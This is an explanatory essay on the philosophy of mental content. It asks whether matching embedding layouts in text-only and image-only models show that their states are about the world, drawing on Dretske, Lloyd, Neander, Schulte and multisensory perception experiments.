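# Does agreement between text and vision models show that their states are about the world?

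## Near causes, far causes and what a state is about

In the philosophy of mind, the content of a state is what the state is about, which determines what would make it correct or mistaken. For example, the belief that there is a dog on the lawn is mistaken if the animal is really a fox. Philosophers disagree about how a physical thing, such as a pattern of firing neurons, comes to have content. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind language models and image models. Engineers train many of these networks only to predict parts of their input, and the networks' internal states might be about the input itself (pixels or pieces of words) or about the things in the world that produced it.

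One proposed way to find out whether networks' states are about the world is to compare a network trained only on text with one trained only on pictures. If the two organise things in the same way, perhaps both have picked up on what the text and pictures represent.

Suppose a dog is lying on a lawn. One person photographs it, and another writes "a brown dog asleep on the grass". Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, use a scene much like this to trace how one animal ends up as two lists of numbers in two machines. The photograph reaches a vision model as a grid of pixel values. The caption reaches a language model as a string of tokens, the words or pieces of words into which software cuts a text. So there are two causal chains:

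- dog → reflected light → camera sensor → pixel grid → state of the vision model
- dog → reflected light → the writer's eyes and brain → caption → tokens → state of the language model

A proximal cause is a cause at the system's input surface, such as the pixel grid, the tokens or, for a person looking at the lawn, the pattern of light on the retina. A distal cause lies further out, and here it is the dog. Each causal chain from the dog to a system is a channel, and the dog is the common cause of what arrives through both channels.

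### How far out, and how wide

The simplest theory of content is that a state is about whatever causes it. Nobody accepts this "crude causal theory", as Garson notes in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, because a state has many causes. When someone sees a dog, both the dog and the pattern on the retina cause the state in their brain. The distality problem is to explain why the state is about the dog and not about a nearer cause in the same chain. Hardly anyone doubts that human perception is about the far cause, but it is hard to say what makes this so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of people who see a chair across the room and try to walk over and sit on it, which would make no sense if they took themselves to be confronted with a pattern of retinal firings.

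Statistics might seem to help. Perhaps the state is about whichever cause makes it most likely to occur. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, prove that a rule like this can never pick out the dog. Write B for the occurrence of the state, P for the proximal pattern and D for the presence of the dog, and suppose that the dog affects the state only by way of the pattern. Then, once it is settled whether P occurs, adding D makes no difference to the probability of B. (Philosophers say that the near cause "screens off" the far one.) It follows that

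Pr(B | D) = Pr(B | P) × Pr(P | D) + Pr(B | not P) × Pr(not P | D).

Pr(B | D) is a weighted average of the state's probability with the pattern and its probability without it, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. For example, if a dog produces the pattern 80% of the time, and the state occurs 90% of the time with the pattern and 10% of the time without it, then Pr(B | D) is 0.74, while Pr(B | P) is 0.90. Other figures would change the difference, but Pr(B | D) would never exceed Pr(B | P).

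Artiga and Sebastián give an example from neuroscience in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. Neuroscientists usually take cells in the fusiform face area to represent faces. But the activity of those cells normally depends even more closely on activity earlier in the visual pathway, so a theory that says a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical dependence on would imply that the cells represent another part of the brain.

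The disjunction problem is that causal theories have trouble explaining mistakes. When a distant fox at dusk triggers the same state that dogs trigger, we would naturally say that the onlooker has mistaken a fox for a dog. But foxes are then among the state's causes, so a causal theory must explain why the state means "dog" rather than "dog or fox at a distance". If it means the latter, the onlooker has made no mistake. Anything else that triggers the state could be added to its meaning in the same way, so no mistake would ever be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known form of the problem to the philosopher Jerry Fodor in 1984. It also classes the retinal case as a disjunction problem, and many writers do not distinguish the two carefully.

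Roche and Sober rightly distinguish the distality problem from the disjunction problem, since a theory can solve one without solving the other. The distality problem concerns how far along the causal chain a state's content lies, and the disjunction problem concerns how much that content includes at a given link. If a state were about one particular retinal pattern, a slightly different pattern could still trigger it by mistake, so the theory would allow for error but put the content in the wrong place. A state about dogs-or-distant-foxes is about the outside world, but its content is too broad.

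The same split appears in the theories Roche and Sober examine, all of which try to fix content by probabilities alone. One rule chooses the cause that is most probable given the state. It can solve the distality problem, because dogs may produce the state through many retinal patterns, each rarer than dogs. It fails on disjunction, because "dog or fox" is never less probable than "dog". Rules based on how probable the cause makes the state can handle disjunction but fail on distality, for the reason given in the calculation above. Roche and Sober check eight basic theories and 240 combinations of them, and none handles both problems. This does not rule out theories that use something besides probabilities, and Artiga and Sebastián suggest that the missing ingredient may be the state's function.

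Both problems carry over to networks. A state in the vision model that responds to photographs of dogs must also respond to some family of pixel patterns, and it may respond to a photograph of a fox. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about reading meanings off internal states, imagines a neural state that tracks pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also fires for a picture of an impersonator. The statistical link looks the same in both cases, even though we want to call the second firing an error.

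### How prediction training works

A language model is trained on a large collection of text. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this many times. Apart from the text itself, nothing in the procedure refers to dogs, lawns or anything else in the world.

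Pictures do not come divided into a fixed vocabulary, so training a vision model without human labels is less straightforward. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of image models from Meta, describes two broad approaches. One is to hide parts of a picture and train the model to fill them in. If the dog's hind legs are blanked out, the model might have to reconstruct the missing pixels or predict how a network would encode the missing region. Predicting the encoding tends to yield higher-level features.

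The other approach uses signals between images, and the DINO models do this with paired views. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes the procedure for the first DINO model. The software cuts two large crops from each picture, covering roughly a third of it or more, and eight small ones. A "student" network processes all ten crops, and a "teacher" network, whose settings are a running average of the student's, processes only the large ones. Training pushes the student's summary of one crop towards the teacher's summary of another crop from the same picture. (The second version, DINOv2, also uses hidden patches.) A crop of the dog's head and a crop of its whole body share few pixel values, so the summaries have to draw on something more stable than pixel values. That could be the dog, but it could also be the camera's colour cast or the grass in the background. Whichever it is, both crops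 come from the same pixel grid.

Success at prediction doesn't settle what a model's states are about. Given the words "the dog wagged its", a good language model assigns a high probability to "tail". It could do so with a state about dogs and their tails, or with one about the word "dog" and the words that usually follow it. If both lead to the same probabilities, training doesn't favor either one.

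*Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further, arguing that even if a language model builds a model of the world because that is an efficient way to learn the text, its states should be judged only by how much they contribute to predicting the next token. On this view, a state is not flawed simply because it is false. If everyone who wrote captions for a park called the local fox a dog, a model that learned to predict "dog" there would be doing exactly what its training rewards.

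On the other side, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that people produced the strings in the training data, often while dealing with the things the strings mention, and that this history may be enough to connect a model's words to those things. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) draws a comparison with Aristotle, whom people today can think about even though they are connected to him only through texts and testimony. The comparison shows that a long chain through other people's words does not rule out content. It does less to show that next-token prediction supplies the rest of what content needs, because people who think about Aristotle also do much more than predict text. The paper also reports the worry, which it attributes to Butlin, that the task stays entirely within language.

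A similar question arises about brains. Predictive processing is the theory that brains perceive by predicting sensory input from a model of its hidden causes and correcting the errors. In *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, Wiese (2016) still had to ask what the states in such a system are about.

### Agreement as a test

A language model and a vision model can be compared because both encode an input as an embedding, a list of numbers that fixes a point in a space with many dimensions. The individual numbers are no use for comparison because, as Ramidi and Scharp note, training the same system twice on the same data from different random starting points gives two different lists for "cat". But the layout of the points survives retraining, so "cat" lies close to "kitten" and far from "truck" both times.

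Distances can therefore be compared even between models with nothing in common at the input. Let f be the language model's encoding and g the vision model's. The models agree about dogs, foxes and trucks to the extent that

similarity of f("dog") and f("fox") ≈ similarity of g(dog photo) and g(fox photo),

and likewise for the other pairs. The proposed test is to measure this over many items. A string of tokens does not look like a grid of pixels, so if the two layouts match, something has to explain it, and an obvious candidate is the common cause: the animals themselves, and how alike they are.

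Suppose the match turns up. There are three different things that someone might conclude from it:

1. The models share structure, in that they treat the same things as similar.
2. Their states carry information about the world, in that the states vary with what is out there.
3. Their states are about the world, in that a "dog" state is correct if there is a dog and mistaken if there is only a fox.

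The measurement bears directly on shared structure and on nothing more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that two models can have similar layouts without being sensitive to the same property of their inputs. Ramidi and Scharp accept that the structure is shared and take no stand on whether it is accurate. They also have a good awkward case in dragons. The word "dragon" sits near the words for serpents and monsters in English and in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons sit near pictures of serpents and monsters. The layouts match, and no dragon ever caused any of it. (There is still a common cause of a kind, in the stories and paintings that people have passed on, but it isn't a dragon.)

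Roughly, a state carries information about dogs if its occurrence changes the probability that a dog is there. Artiga and Sebastián observe that anything with causes and effects carries information about them. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, and the pixel grid of a dog image carries information about the dog before any model processes it. A researcher can also read a fact off a model's states even if the model doesn't use that fact.

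A state can be about something only if it can be wrong. Tree rings don't meet this condition, because a tree that adds no ring in a terrible year has not made an error. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that the word "representation" obscures this distinction, because engineers use it for any internal encoding that a model can work with, while philosophers reserve it for states with content. They hold that matching layouts cannot by themselves solve the disjunction problem, since a match gives no reason why a state should mean one thing rather than another that occurs with it. Matching layouts also leave open the distality problem, which is whether a state is about a near cause or a far one. Two models could agree perfectly on how dogs relate to foxes even if one model's states were about tokens and the other's were about pixels.

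Views also differ on what agreement is supposed to do. On the evidential reading, agreement across channels is evidence that a state has distal content, whatever gives the state that content. Two witnesses who tell the same story make it more credible that both saw the event, but the second witness does not change what the first one saw. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reason in a similar way in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They hold that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and they liken the models to scientists whose theories converge on the truth.

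The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the agreement would be if the states were not about the world. Ramidi and Scharp quote Søgaard's explanation that words people use together, such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping", tend to refer to things that occur together. If so, text and photographs both reflect some of the world's statistics, and states that were only about tokens could therefore have the same layout as states that were only about pixels. The more of the agreement this explains, the less the agreement favours distal content.

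On the constitutive reading, agreement across channels is part of what gives a state its distal content. The idea goes back to the philosopher Fred Dretske, who proposed that a creature with several routes to one thing, and the ability to learn new ones, can have states about that thing rather than about the signals along the way. It matters where the channels meet. In a person, the sight of a dog and the sound of its bark can set off the same state, but in two models trained apart, the photograph sets off one state and the caption another, and a researcher lines them up afterwards.

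## Philosophical arguments that several routes to one cause fix content

Dretske made the argument in "Misrepresentation" (1986) to explain how a state could be wrong. A faulty doorbell may ring when nobody is at the door. The ring then carries no information about visitors, but we still take it to mean that someone has pressed the button, because signalling that is the doorbell's function. Dretske called this functional meaning (summarized in Feser 2010). People give doorbells their function, but Dretske thought an animal's biological needs could give functions to its internal states without anyone deciding on them.

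Functions alone don't settle whether a state is about a distant cause or a nearer one. One of Dretske's examples is a bacterium with a tiny internal magnet that detects geomagnetic north. If someone holds a bar magnet beside it, the bacterium swims the wrong way. We could say that its internal state misrepresented where north is, but we could equally say that the state was about the direction of the local magnetic field and was correct. Garson quotes Dretske as conceding that a creature with only one way of detecting something has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

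### Either signal is enough

Dretske's solution was to add a second way of detecting the same thing. Suppose that a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A distal cause F (the snake) produces two different signals, S1 (a pattern on the retina) and S2 (a rattle in the ear).
2. Either signal is enough, by itself, to set off the same internal state R.
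3. R is not about S1, because it has just as good a claim to be about S2.
4. R is not about S2, for the same reason.
5. Both signals come from F, so F is the only candidate that does not require an arbitrary choice.

The signals need not come from different senses, since one sense might pick up two different signs of the same thing. Dretske also assumed that the system has the function of helping the animal detect F. Given that function, he argued, R can indicate that a snake is present without indicating which signal led to R.

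The obvious objection is that R might be about "S1 or S2". Suppose the rat goes into state R 100 times, 60 times after seeing something and 40 times after hearing something, and that a snake is really there on 95 of those occasions. Then

Pr(S1 | R) = 0.60, Pr(S2 | R) = 0.40, Pr(snake | R) = 0.95, Pr(S1 or S2 | R) = 1.

Given R, the snake is more probable than either signal alone but less probable than "S1 or S2". Changing the figures would not make the snake more probable than "S1 or S2". If R only ever occurs after one of the two signals, "S1 or S2" has a probability of 1 given R, and no distal cause can be more probable than that. Roche and Sober note that, similarly, the disjunction of the many retinal patterns that a dog produces may be at least as probable as the dog.

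Dretske replied that some creatures can learn new signs. If the rat often smells snakes while seeing or hearing them, the smell may come to trigger R by itself. The list of triggers then grows from two to three, and it may grow again. Dretske accepted that the list is finite at any given time. But if R has the same content throughout the rat's life, that content can be "snake" but not any list of signals.

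Garson thinks Dretske conceded too much by speaking as though R had two contents, one that changes with the list and one that does not. If content depends on function, R can be about the list only if some mechanism has the function of producing R in response to that list. No mechanism shared by the whole species has that function. The rats share a mechanism whose function is to produce R in response to whatever signals learning recruits.

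But "any signal that learning has recruited" is itself a candidate for what R is about. It describes something at the input surface, and it fits throughout the rat's life. The learning mechanism has no direct access to snakes either, since it adds the smell only because the smell arrives with the sight or the sound. To explain why R is about snakes and not about this open-ended family of signals, a follower of Dretske has to go back to function and say that the rat's ancestors benefited from linking these signals because the signals came from snakes. This answer seems reasonable, but it means that the explanation depends more on function, and less on the number of routes, than it first seemed to.

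### Both signals at once

In his 1989 book *Simple Minds*, the philosopher Dan Lloyd kept the idea of several channels but dropped the learning. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, sets out the theory before criticising it. Lloyd starts from probability: an internal event r can represent an outside event o only if r makes a difference to the probability of o, so that Pr(o | r) ≠ Pr(o). Dependence of this kind runs both ways, but representation does not. The name "Fred" represents Fred, and Fred does not represent the name. Lloyd therefore adds a rule for direction, on which b depends on a if Pr(a | b) is greater than Pr(b | a). He then gives three conditions that are together sufficient for r to be a representation:

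1. The multiple channel condition: r occurs only when at least two earlier events in the system occur together. An "and-gate", a device that produces an output only when all its inputs are on, works like this. A device that goes by majority vote also qualifies.
2. The convergence condition: there are single events that can each set off all of those earlier events. Whichever of these single events is most probable given r is what r represents. If two are equally probable, r is ambiguous.
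3. The uptake condition: r is able to cause another representation or some noticeable behaviour.

Lloyd's example is an imaginary device called Squint, which lives on a flat plane and has to move towards light to survive. Its two light detectors have fields of view that cross in a small region ahead. When both detectors fire, an and-gate outputs a signal, r, and a motor drives Squint forward.

If each detector misfires 1% of the time in the dark, independently of the other, both misfire together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. Suppose there is a light in the crossing region 10% of the time and the detectors never miss it. When a given detector fires, the probability that a light is there is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 91.7%. When both fire, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001), or about 99.9%.

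These figures depend heavily on the detectors misfiring independently. If half of each detector's misfires came from a fault that set off both, such as a power surge, the two would misfire together about 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often as if their misfires were independent.

Lloyd's state requires both signals, while Dretske's requires only one, so the two systems make very different kinds of error. Under the table's assumptions, each detector misfires in the dark 1% of the time and responds to a real light 95% of the time, independently of the others.

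| Arrangement | False alarms in the dark | Responses to a real light |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 95% |
| Either of two detectors (Dretske) | 1.99% | 99.75% |
| Both of two detectors (Lloyd) | 0.01% | 90.25% |
| At least two of three detectors (Lloyd's majority vote) | 0.03% | 99.3% |

One channel checks another only in Lloyd's arrangements. The kangaroo rat's eyes and ears never have to agree on any one occasion, so Dretske's argument doesn't rely on agreement in the sense of two signals supporting each other at the same moment.

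Squint can still make mistakes, because each detector also responds to lights nearer or farther than the crossing region. Two separate lights, one in each field of view, can therefore set off r. Lloyd gives two reasons for saying that r represents a single light in the crossing region rather than a pair of lights elsewhere. First, only natural events can be contents. Reproduction is a natural event with parts, but giving birth and withdrawing $10,000 from a bank do not make up one event, and neither do two unconnected lights. Second, pairs are rarer. If each region contains a light 10% of the time, independently of the others, a particular pair will both contain one only 1% of the time. So when two separate lights set off r, it misrepresents them as a single light in the crossing region.

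### Aizawa's objections

A set of dominoes can meet all three of Lloyd's conditions. In Aizawa's example, a first domino knocks over two others. A fourth falls only if both of those fall, and it knocks over a line of dominoes that starts a motor. There are two channels, they converge on the first domino, and the fourth domino's fall causes a kind of behaviour. Yet nobody would say that the fourth domino is thinking about the first, or that it could be mistaken. Its fall carries information about the first only as tree rings do about a tree's age. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theories distinguish it from the non-natural kind.

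Lloyd could accept the result, since Squint is hardly more complicated than the dominoes. Or he could say that Squint differs from them because its detectors evolved to find light. But history plays no role in his theory, so he would have to change it to use that reply.

Aizawa also asks why the number of channels should matter. Lloyd's answer is reliability. In his story, Squint's ancestors had one detector, its misfires were harmful, and a second detector made them rarer. Suppose an accident leaves Squint with one working channel, and surgeons can perform only one of two operations. They could split the channel into two noisier ones. If each new channel misfires 20% of the time, both will misfire together 4% of the time, compared with 1% for the channel they replaced. Squint would then meet Lloyd's conditions again but be worse at finding light. Or they could improve the single channel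 until it misfires only 0.01% of the time. Squint would then be as reliable as before the accident but would fail the multiple channel condition.

Lloyd therefore has to choose between reliability and the number of channels. If reliability matters, he needs to say how much is enough. Reliability comes in degrees and representation generally does not, so a cut-off at 67%, 75% or 90% would look arbitrary. If the number of channels matters in its own right, the theory has trouble with a person who has one working ear, since such a person can follow a conversation or describe a trumpet solo much as anyone else can. One could count the many nerve cells behind the ear as separate channels, but those all converge on the eardrum, so by Lloyd's rule the listener would be thinking about vibrations in an eardrum and not about a trumpet.

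The one-eared listener does not strictly refute Lloyd, who offered his conditions as sufficient, not necessary. A defender might add that the listener has probably also seen and touched trumpets, which would supply the missing channels. That reply works less well for a bird the listener has only ever heard. The listener seems able to think about the bird, so a second channel can't be what generally lets us think about distal things.

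More seriously, Lloyd's theory picks out the wrong link in the causal chain. A light in the crossing region can set off r only if light travels from there to both detectors. Aizawa argues that the travelling light must therefore be more probable, given r, than the light in the region itself. The travelling light also seems to be a single natural event by Lloyd's standards, so his rule selects the nearer link, which is the mistake he wanted the extra channel to prevent. Aizawa concludes that the theory would even class Squint's responses to a light in the crossing region as errors. This goes too far, since light does travel to the detectors on those occasions and r would represent it correctly. But error does disappear if the content moves one step further in, to light striking the two detectors, wherever it came from, because the two distant lights then no longer cause a mistake.

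Adding a channel may not narrow down the possible causes of a state. Lloyd denied that a one-eyed Squint could represent anything, because its state would indicate a light anywhere along one line of sight. Aizawa gives the one-eyed Squint a second detector with the same field of view. It now has two channels and meets Lloyd's conditions for representation, but it is no better at telling near lights from far ones. The original Squint could tell them apart because its detectors pointed in from different angles, so the benefit depends on how the channels differ rather than on their number.

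Roche and Sober's results suggest that a small change will not fix a theory like Lloyd's. Even their closest equivalent to it, the rule that picks the cause most probable given the state, only narrowly favours the distal cause in their example, where the state makes the distal cause 67.6% probable and the proximal cause 63.2% probable. The proximal cause never occurs without the distal one, so the whole 4.4-point margin comes from occasions when the distal cause and the state occur without the proximal cause. For Squint, this would take a light hidden by fog and two misfires at the same moment. It would be strange for a state's content to depend on such coincidences.

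Roche and Sober also tried rules based on correlation and mutual information (a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another), but neither solved the distality problem. One rather contrived rule, which compares squared probabilities, solved the distality problem and their basic version of the disjunction problem. It failed when they added the natural assumption that dogs and distant foxes each make the state more likely.

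Highest-probability rules also have trouble determining how specific a content should be. Suppose Squint's detectors respond to cardinals. "Physical object" is always at least as probable as "bird", so the rule seems to make every content extremely general. If we compare only specific kinds of bird, the rule may give "large male cardinal two feet away", because large, bright, nearby birds are the easiest to detect. Squint would then be mistaken whenever it detected a small female cardinal, even if it caught and ate the bird. Aizawa looked to Dretske's later theory, from 1988, in which content depends on what a state has acquired the function of indicating.

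### Selection and constancy

Karen Neander, who also bases content on function, offers a solution to the distality problem that needs only one channel. Her main example is a group of cells in the toad's midbrain, called T5(2) cells, that respond to worms. Evolution selected the toad's visual system for responding to worms and also for responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, since the system does the first by doing the second. But the two are not on a par. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories explains, responding to the retinal pattern was a means of responding to the worm, and not the other way round. Garson describes the same idea as an asymmetry of information: the retinal pattern carries information about the worm, while the worm does not carry information about the pattern. In Neander's theory, the asymmetry makes the distal cause the content.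 (Strictly, she thinks that the cells represent something small and elongated that moves along its longer axis, whether or not it is a worm.)

Neander's rule would explain how the one-eared listener can think about trumpets, but it may also imply that some states are about causes that are too remote. Peter Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. These toads respond to potassium by responding to redness, so under Neander's rule their visual state would be about potassium. Neander wanted such states to be about visible surface features. Her theory usually excludes hidden features because they play no part in causing the response, but here the potassium causes the redness.

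Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, proposes a different solution based on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a stable feature of an object while the input from it changes. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches, although its image on the retina grows. The toad's cells respond in the same way to an object 1 cm high whether it is about 29 cm away, where its image on the retina covers 2 degrees, or less than 2 cm away, where it covers 32 degrees. No single retinal pattern is present every time the cells perform their function, so Schulte concludes that the content must be the object, which is always present.

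As with Dretske's rat, someone could reply that the state is about this pattern or that pattern or any of many others. Schulte rules this out by requiring the content to be the most natural of the state's normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive one. If several causes are equally natural, the content is the nearest one, so the toads in the potassium example represent a red speck.

Garson objects that constancy is only a special case of a mechanism Dretske had already described, which turns many different inputs into one internal state. Schulte's argument for constancy is the same as Dretske's more general argument, so Garson sees no reason for the restriction. (Schulte's theory covers only perceptual states, which usually belong to one sense, and this may justify the restriction.) Garson also calls the naturalness requirement ad hoc, because Schulte adds it only to get rid of the unwanted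 list, whereas Dretske's appeal to learning relies on an ability that some animals really have. Third, Garson says the potassium example doesn't concern distality, because everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect and the only question is which of the insect's properties it represents.

Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that these criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative has two fundamental problems: an empirical problem and a problem of changing response functions. The empirical problem could arise because learning helps only if it can add new triggers for the state in question, and it may not be able to do so for a toad's worm-detecting cells. The second problem could arise because Garson's defence of Dretske needs a system's response function, its function of responding to a particular thing, to stay the same while the triggers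 change. If a rat that learns the smell of snakes also gains the function of responding to that smell, its functions change along with its list of triggers, and its state on any given day might be about that day's list.

Constancy has a problem too, because of how it works. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, imagines two surfaces side by side, a white one that reflects all the light falling on it and a grey one that reflects half. Under light of intensity 6, they send intensities of 6 and 3 to the eye. If the light is halved, they send 3 and 1.5. The white surface now sends what the grey one sent before, yet it still looks white. An early theory explains this by saying that the visual system treats whichever region sends the most light as white and judges the other regions relative to it. On this theory, the visual system relies on a feature of the input that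 stayed the same throughout, which is that the first region was the brighter of the two. The state is present whenever that feature is, even when no white surface causes it. For example, if light of intensity 3 falls on the white surface and light of intensity 9 on the grey one, the eye receives 3 and 4.5, and the grey surface looks white.

Schulte could say that being white is more natural than being the brightest region in the input. Balthazar doubts this, because the colour of a surface often depends on the gaps between its electrons' energy levels, and so involves relations between things just as relative brightness does. One could instead identify colour with the surface's tendency to reflect certain proportions of light, but that tendency can have many physical bases, which makes it look disjunctive.

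The difficulty with colour is general. A perceptual system can use only its input, so whenever it reliably detects a distal cause, some feature of the input, perhaps a very complicated one, must trigger the state. "S1 or S2" is a simple example of such a feature, and adding more routes only makes the feature more complicated. Several routes therefore can't rule out a proximal content by themselves. Each theory needs a further reason to reject the complicated feature as the content, which is why Dretske appeals to learning, Lloyd to natural events, Neander to means and ends, and Schulte to naturalness.

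### What each theory requires of a system

The theories make different demands on how a system is built and on how it came to be that way.

| Theory | How the system must work | What history it must have |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Each of several signals can trigger one state by itself, and learning can add new signals | It has gained the function of detecting the distal cause |
| Lloyd | A state occurs only when several channels are active together, and it can affect behaviour or another representation | None |
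| Neander | One channel is enough | Selection favoured responding to the proximal cause as a means of responding to the distal one |
| Schulte | A state stays the same when the input changes but the distal cause does not | Selection favoured the system for responding to the distal cause while the input varied |

The last entry in the table follows from another of Balthazar's examples. Suppose an animal's visual system could cope with changes in lighting, but all its ancestors lived under one unchanging light. The same proximal pattern would then have been present every time the system helped an ancestor survive. There would be as much reason to identify the content with that pattern as with the distal cause, even though the animal has the ability Schulte requires. So testing what a system can do now would not be enough to show that it meets Schulte's conditions.

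Dretske's and Lloyd's requirements both concern a single state on which several channels converge, so two separate systems with one channel each could not meet them merely by having similar states. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory also requires a system to produce its results in response to a range of inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes just meets it. Shea is more flexible about history, because the necessary function can come from learning within a single lifetime or from a designer.

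## Agreement between the senses in theory and in experiments on people

Dretske and Lloyd both relied on channels that converge on one internal state. Sensory channels converge at many points in the human brain, and psychologists can measure what happens when the signals agree or conflict. Much of this work treats perception as a search for the causes of sensory signals, an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz. Predictive processing is the most ambitious modern version of that idea.

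### Predicting signals from their causes

A brain receives the effects of a dog, such as light on the retina and sound in the ear, and has to work back from them to the dog. Wiese puts the predictive approach into a simplified equation:

s = g(c) + ω

Here s is the sensory signal, c is the hidden cause, g describes how causes of that kind produce signals, and ω is noise. Suppose the brain currently estimates that the cause is a dog two metres away. It computes the signal that such a dog should produce, g(c), and compares it with the actual signal. The difference is the prediction error. The brain uses this error to revise its estimate of the cause, and it can also revise its version of g. An error counts for less when the brain expects more noise, so errors from the eyes should count for less in a dark room than in daylight.

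The procedure runs in layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it, and only the error in that prediction travels upwards. In *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy explains that lower layers deal with regularities that change quickly and higher layers with slower ones. When a dog crosses a lawn, the edge of its body passes any given point on the retina in an instant, but the dog stays in view throughout. The brain can also reduce error by acting, for instance by turning the head to bring an expected dog into view. Hohwy assumes, without argument, that brains do nothing except minimise prediction error, which would make perception, attention and action forms of a single process.

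*Surfing Uncertainty* (Clark, 2016) describes the brain's predictions as automatic and non-conscious, and argues that a good way to predict changing sensory signals is to learn about the world that causes them.

A higher layer can predict what several senses will receive from one cause. Suppose someone sees a dog open its mouth and hears a bark within the same tenth of a second. If the bark came from another dog, it could have come at any moment in, for example, a ten-second period, so the chance of a match this close was about 1 in 100. If it came from the dog in view, the match was almost certain. Even if unrelated barks are ten times as common as barks from a dog in view, the odds are still about ten to one that the dog in view barked. A single cause is the more likely explanation here because it predicts the timing, while two separate causes would match only by chance. For the same reason,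 it would be the less likely explanation if the bark came three seconds after the dog closed its mouth.

The binding problem in psychology includes working out which signals come from the same object. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) investigated this problem for sight and touch, and Hohwy (2013), in *The Predictive Mind*, treats binding as an inference about causes. Clark says that a predictive brain needs many and varied sensory surfaces to fully develop its abilities to perceive, understand and act. His claim concerns what such a brain can do, whereas Dretske's argument concerns what states are about.

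### Combining signals that belong together

Kayser and Shams (2015), in *Multisensory Causal Inference in the Brain*, divide the brain's task into finding out which signals come from the same object and working out how best to combine those that do. The combining is easier to describe. Suppose that sight and touch both give an estimate of an object's width, that neither is biased, and that their errors are independent. The most precise combination is then a weighted average:

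estimate = w × seen width + (1 − w) × felt width, where w = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²)

The symbols σ_V and σ_T stand for the typical size (the standard deviation) of the errors in sight and touch. If these are 1 mm and 2 mm, sight gets 80% of the weight. An object that looks 56 mm wide and feels 53 mm wide should then seem 55.4 mm wide. The typical error of this combined estimate is 0.89 mm, smaller than for either sense alone. If blur raises the error of sight to 4 mm, its weight falls to 20% and the combined estimate falls to 53.6 mm.

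Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, asked people to judge the width of objects they could see and feel, and added noise to what they saw. As the noise increased, people relied less on sight until touch dominated, and their judgements closely followed the formula. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* points out that this is difficult because the reliability of each sense varies from one situation to the next, so the brain has to keep adjusting the weights.

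Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, found that people also optimally combine two cues from the same sense, touch. Participants held a disk between thumb and index finger. The distance between the fingers gave one cue to the disk's size, and the dent that its curved edge made in the skin gave another.

The weighted average gives sight the same weight whether the seen and felt widths differ by a millimetre or by a metre. This is a weakness, because someone who looks at one object while holding another should not average the two widths at all.

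### One cause or two

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built a model that also estimates whether two signals have the same cause. It concerns a flash of light and a sound that occur together, and it assumes that they arise as follows:

1. With probability p, the light and the sound have one cause and so share one position, which is more likely to be near the centre than far to the side.
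2. Otherwise they have two causes, whose positions are unrelated.
3. Sight and hearing each add a random error of their own, which gives a seen position v and a heard position a.

The observer knows only v and a. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence,

Pr(one cause | v, a) = p × L₁ / (p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₂),

where L₁ is how probable these two signals would be with one cause, and L₂ is how probable they would be with two. The model assumes that all the errors and positions follow bell curves. Write V and A for the variances of the errors in sight and hearing, and P for the variance of the positions. If the light appears straight ahead, so that v = 0, the ratio works out as

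L₁ / L₂ = √((V + P)(A + P) / D) × exp(−a²P² / (2D(A + P))), with D = VA + VP + AP.

Körding and colleagues estimated these quantities from people's responses. The rounded standard deviations were 2° for sight, 9° for hearing and 12° for the positions, so V = 4, A = 81 and P = 144. The ratio is then about 1.63 × exp(−0.00367a²). The table shows the results if one cause and two causes are equally likely beforehand.

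| Heard position of the sound | Probability of one cause | Best estimate of the sound's position without the light | Best estimate with the light straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 60% | 3.2° | 1.4° |
| 10° | 53% | 6.4° | 3.3° |
| 20° | 27% | 12.8° | 9.6° |
| 30° | 6% | 19.2° | 18.2° |

A single cause is more likely than two until the mismatch reaches about 11.5°. The light shifts the estimate by the largest fraction of the mismatch when the mismatch is small, and it has almost no effect at 30°. The estimates without the light fall short of the heard position because the model gives positions near the centre a higher prior probability.

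Even a perfect match between the light and the sound would raise the probability that they share a cause to only 62%, because hearing is so imprecise that an unrelated sound could easily seem to come from the same place as the light. If hearing were as precise as sight, a perfect match would raise the probability to 81%, and a 10° mismatch would lower it to 1%. So even perfect agreement between imprecise signals is weak evidence of a common cause.

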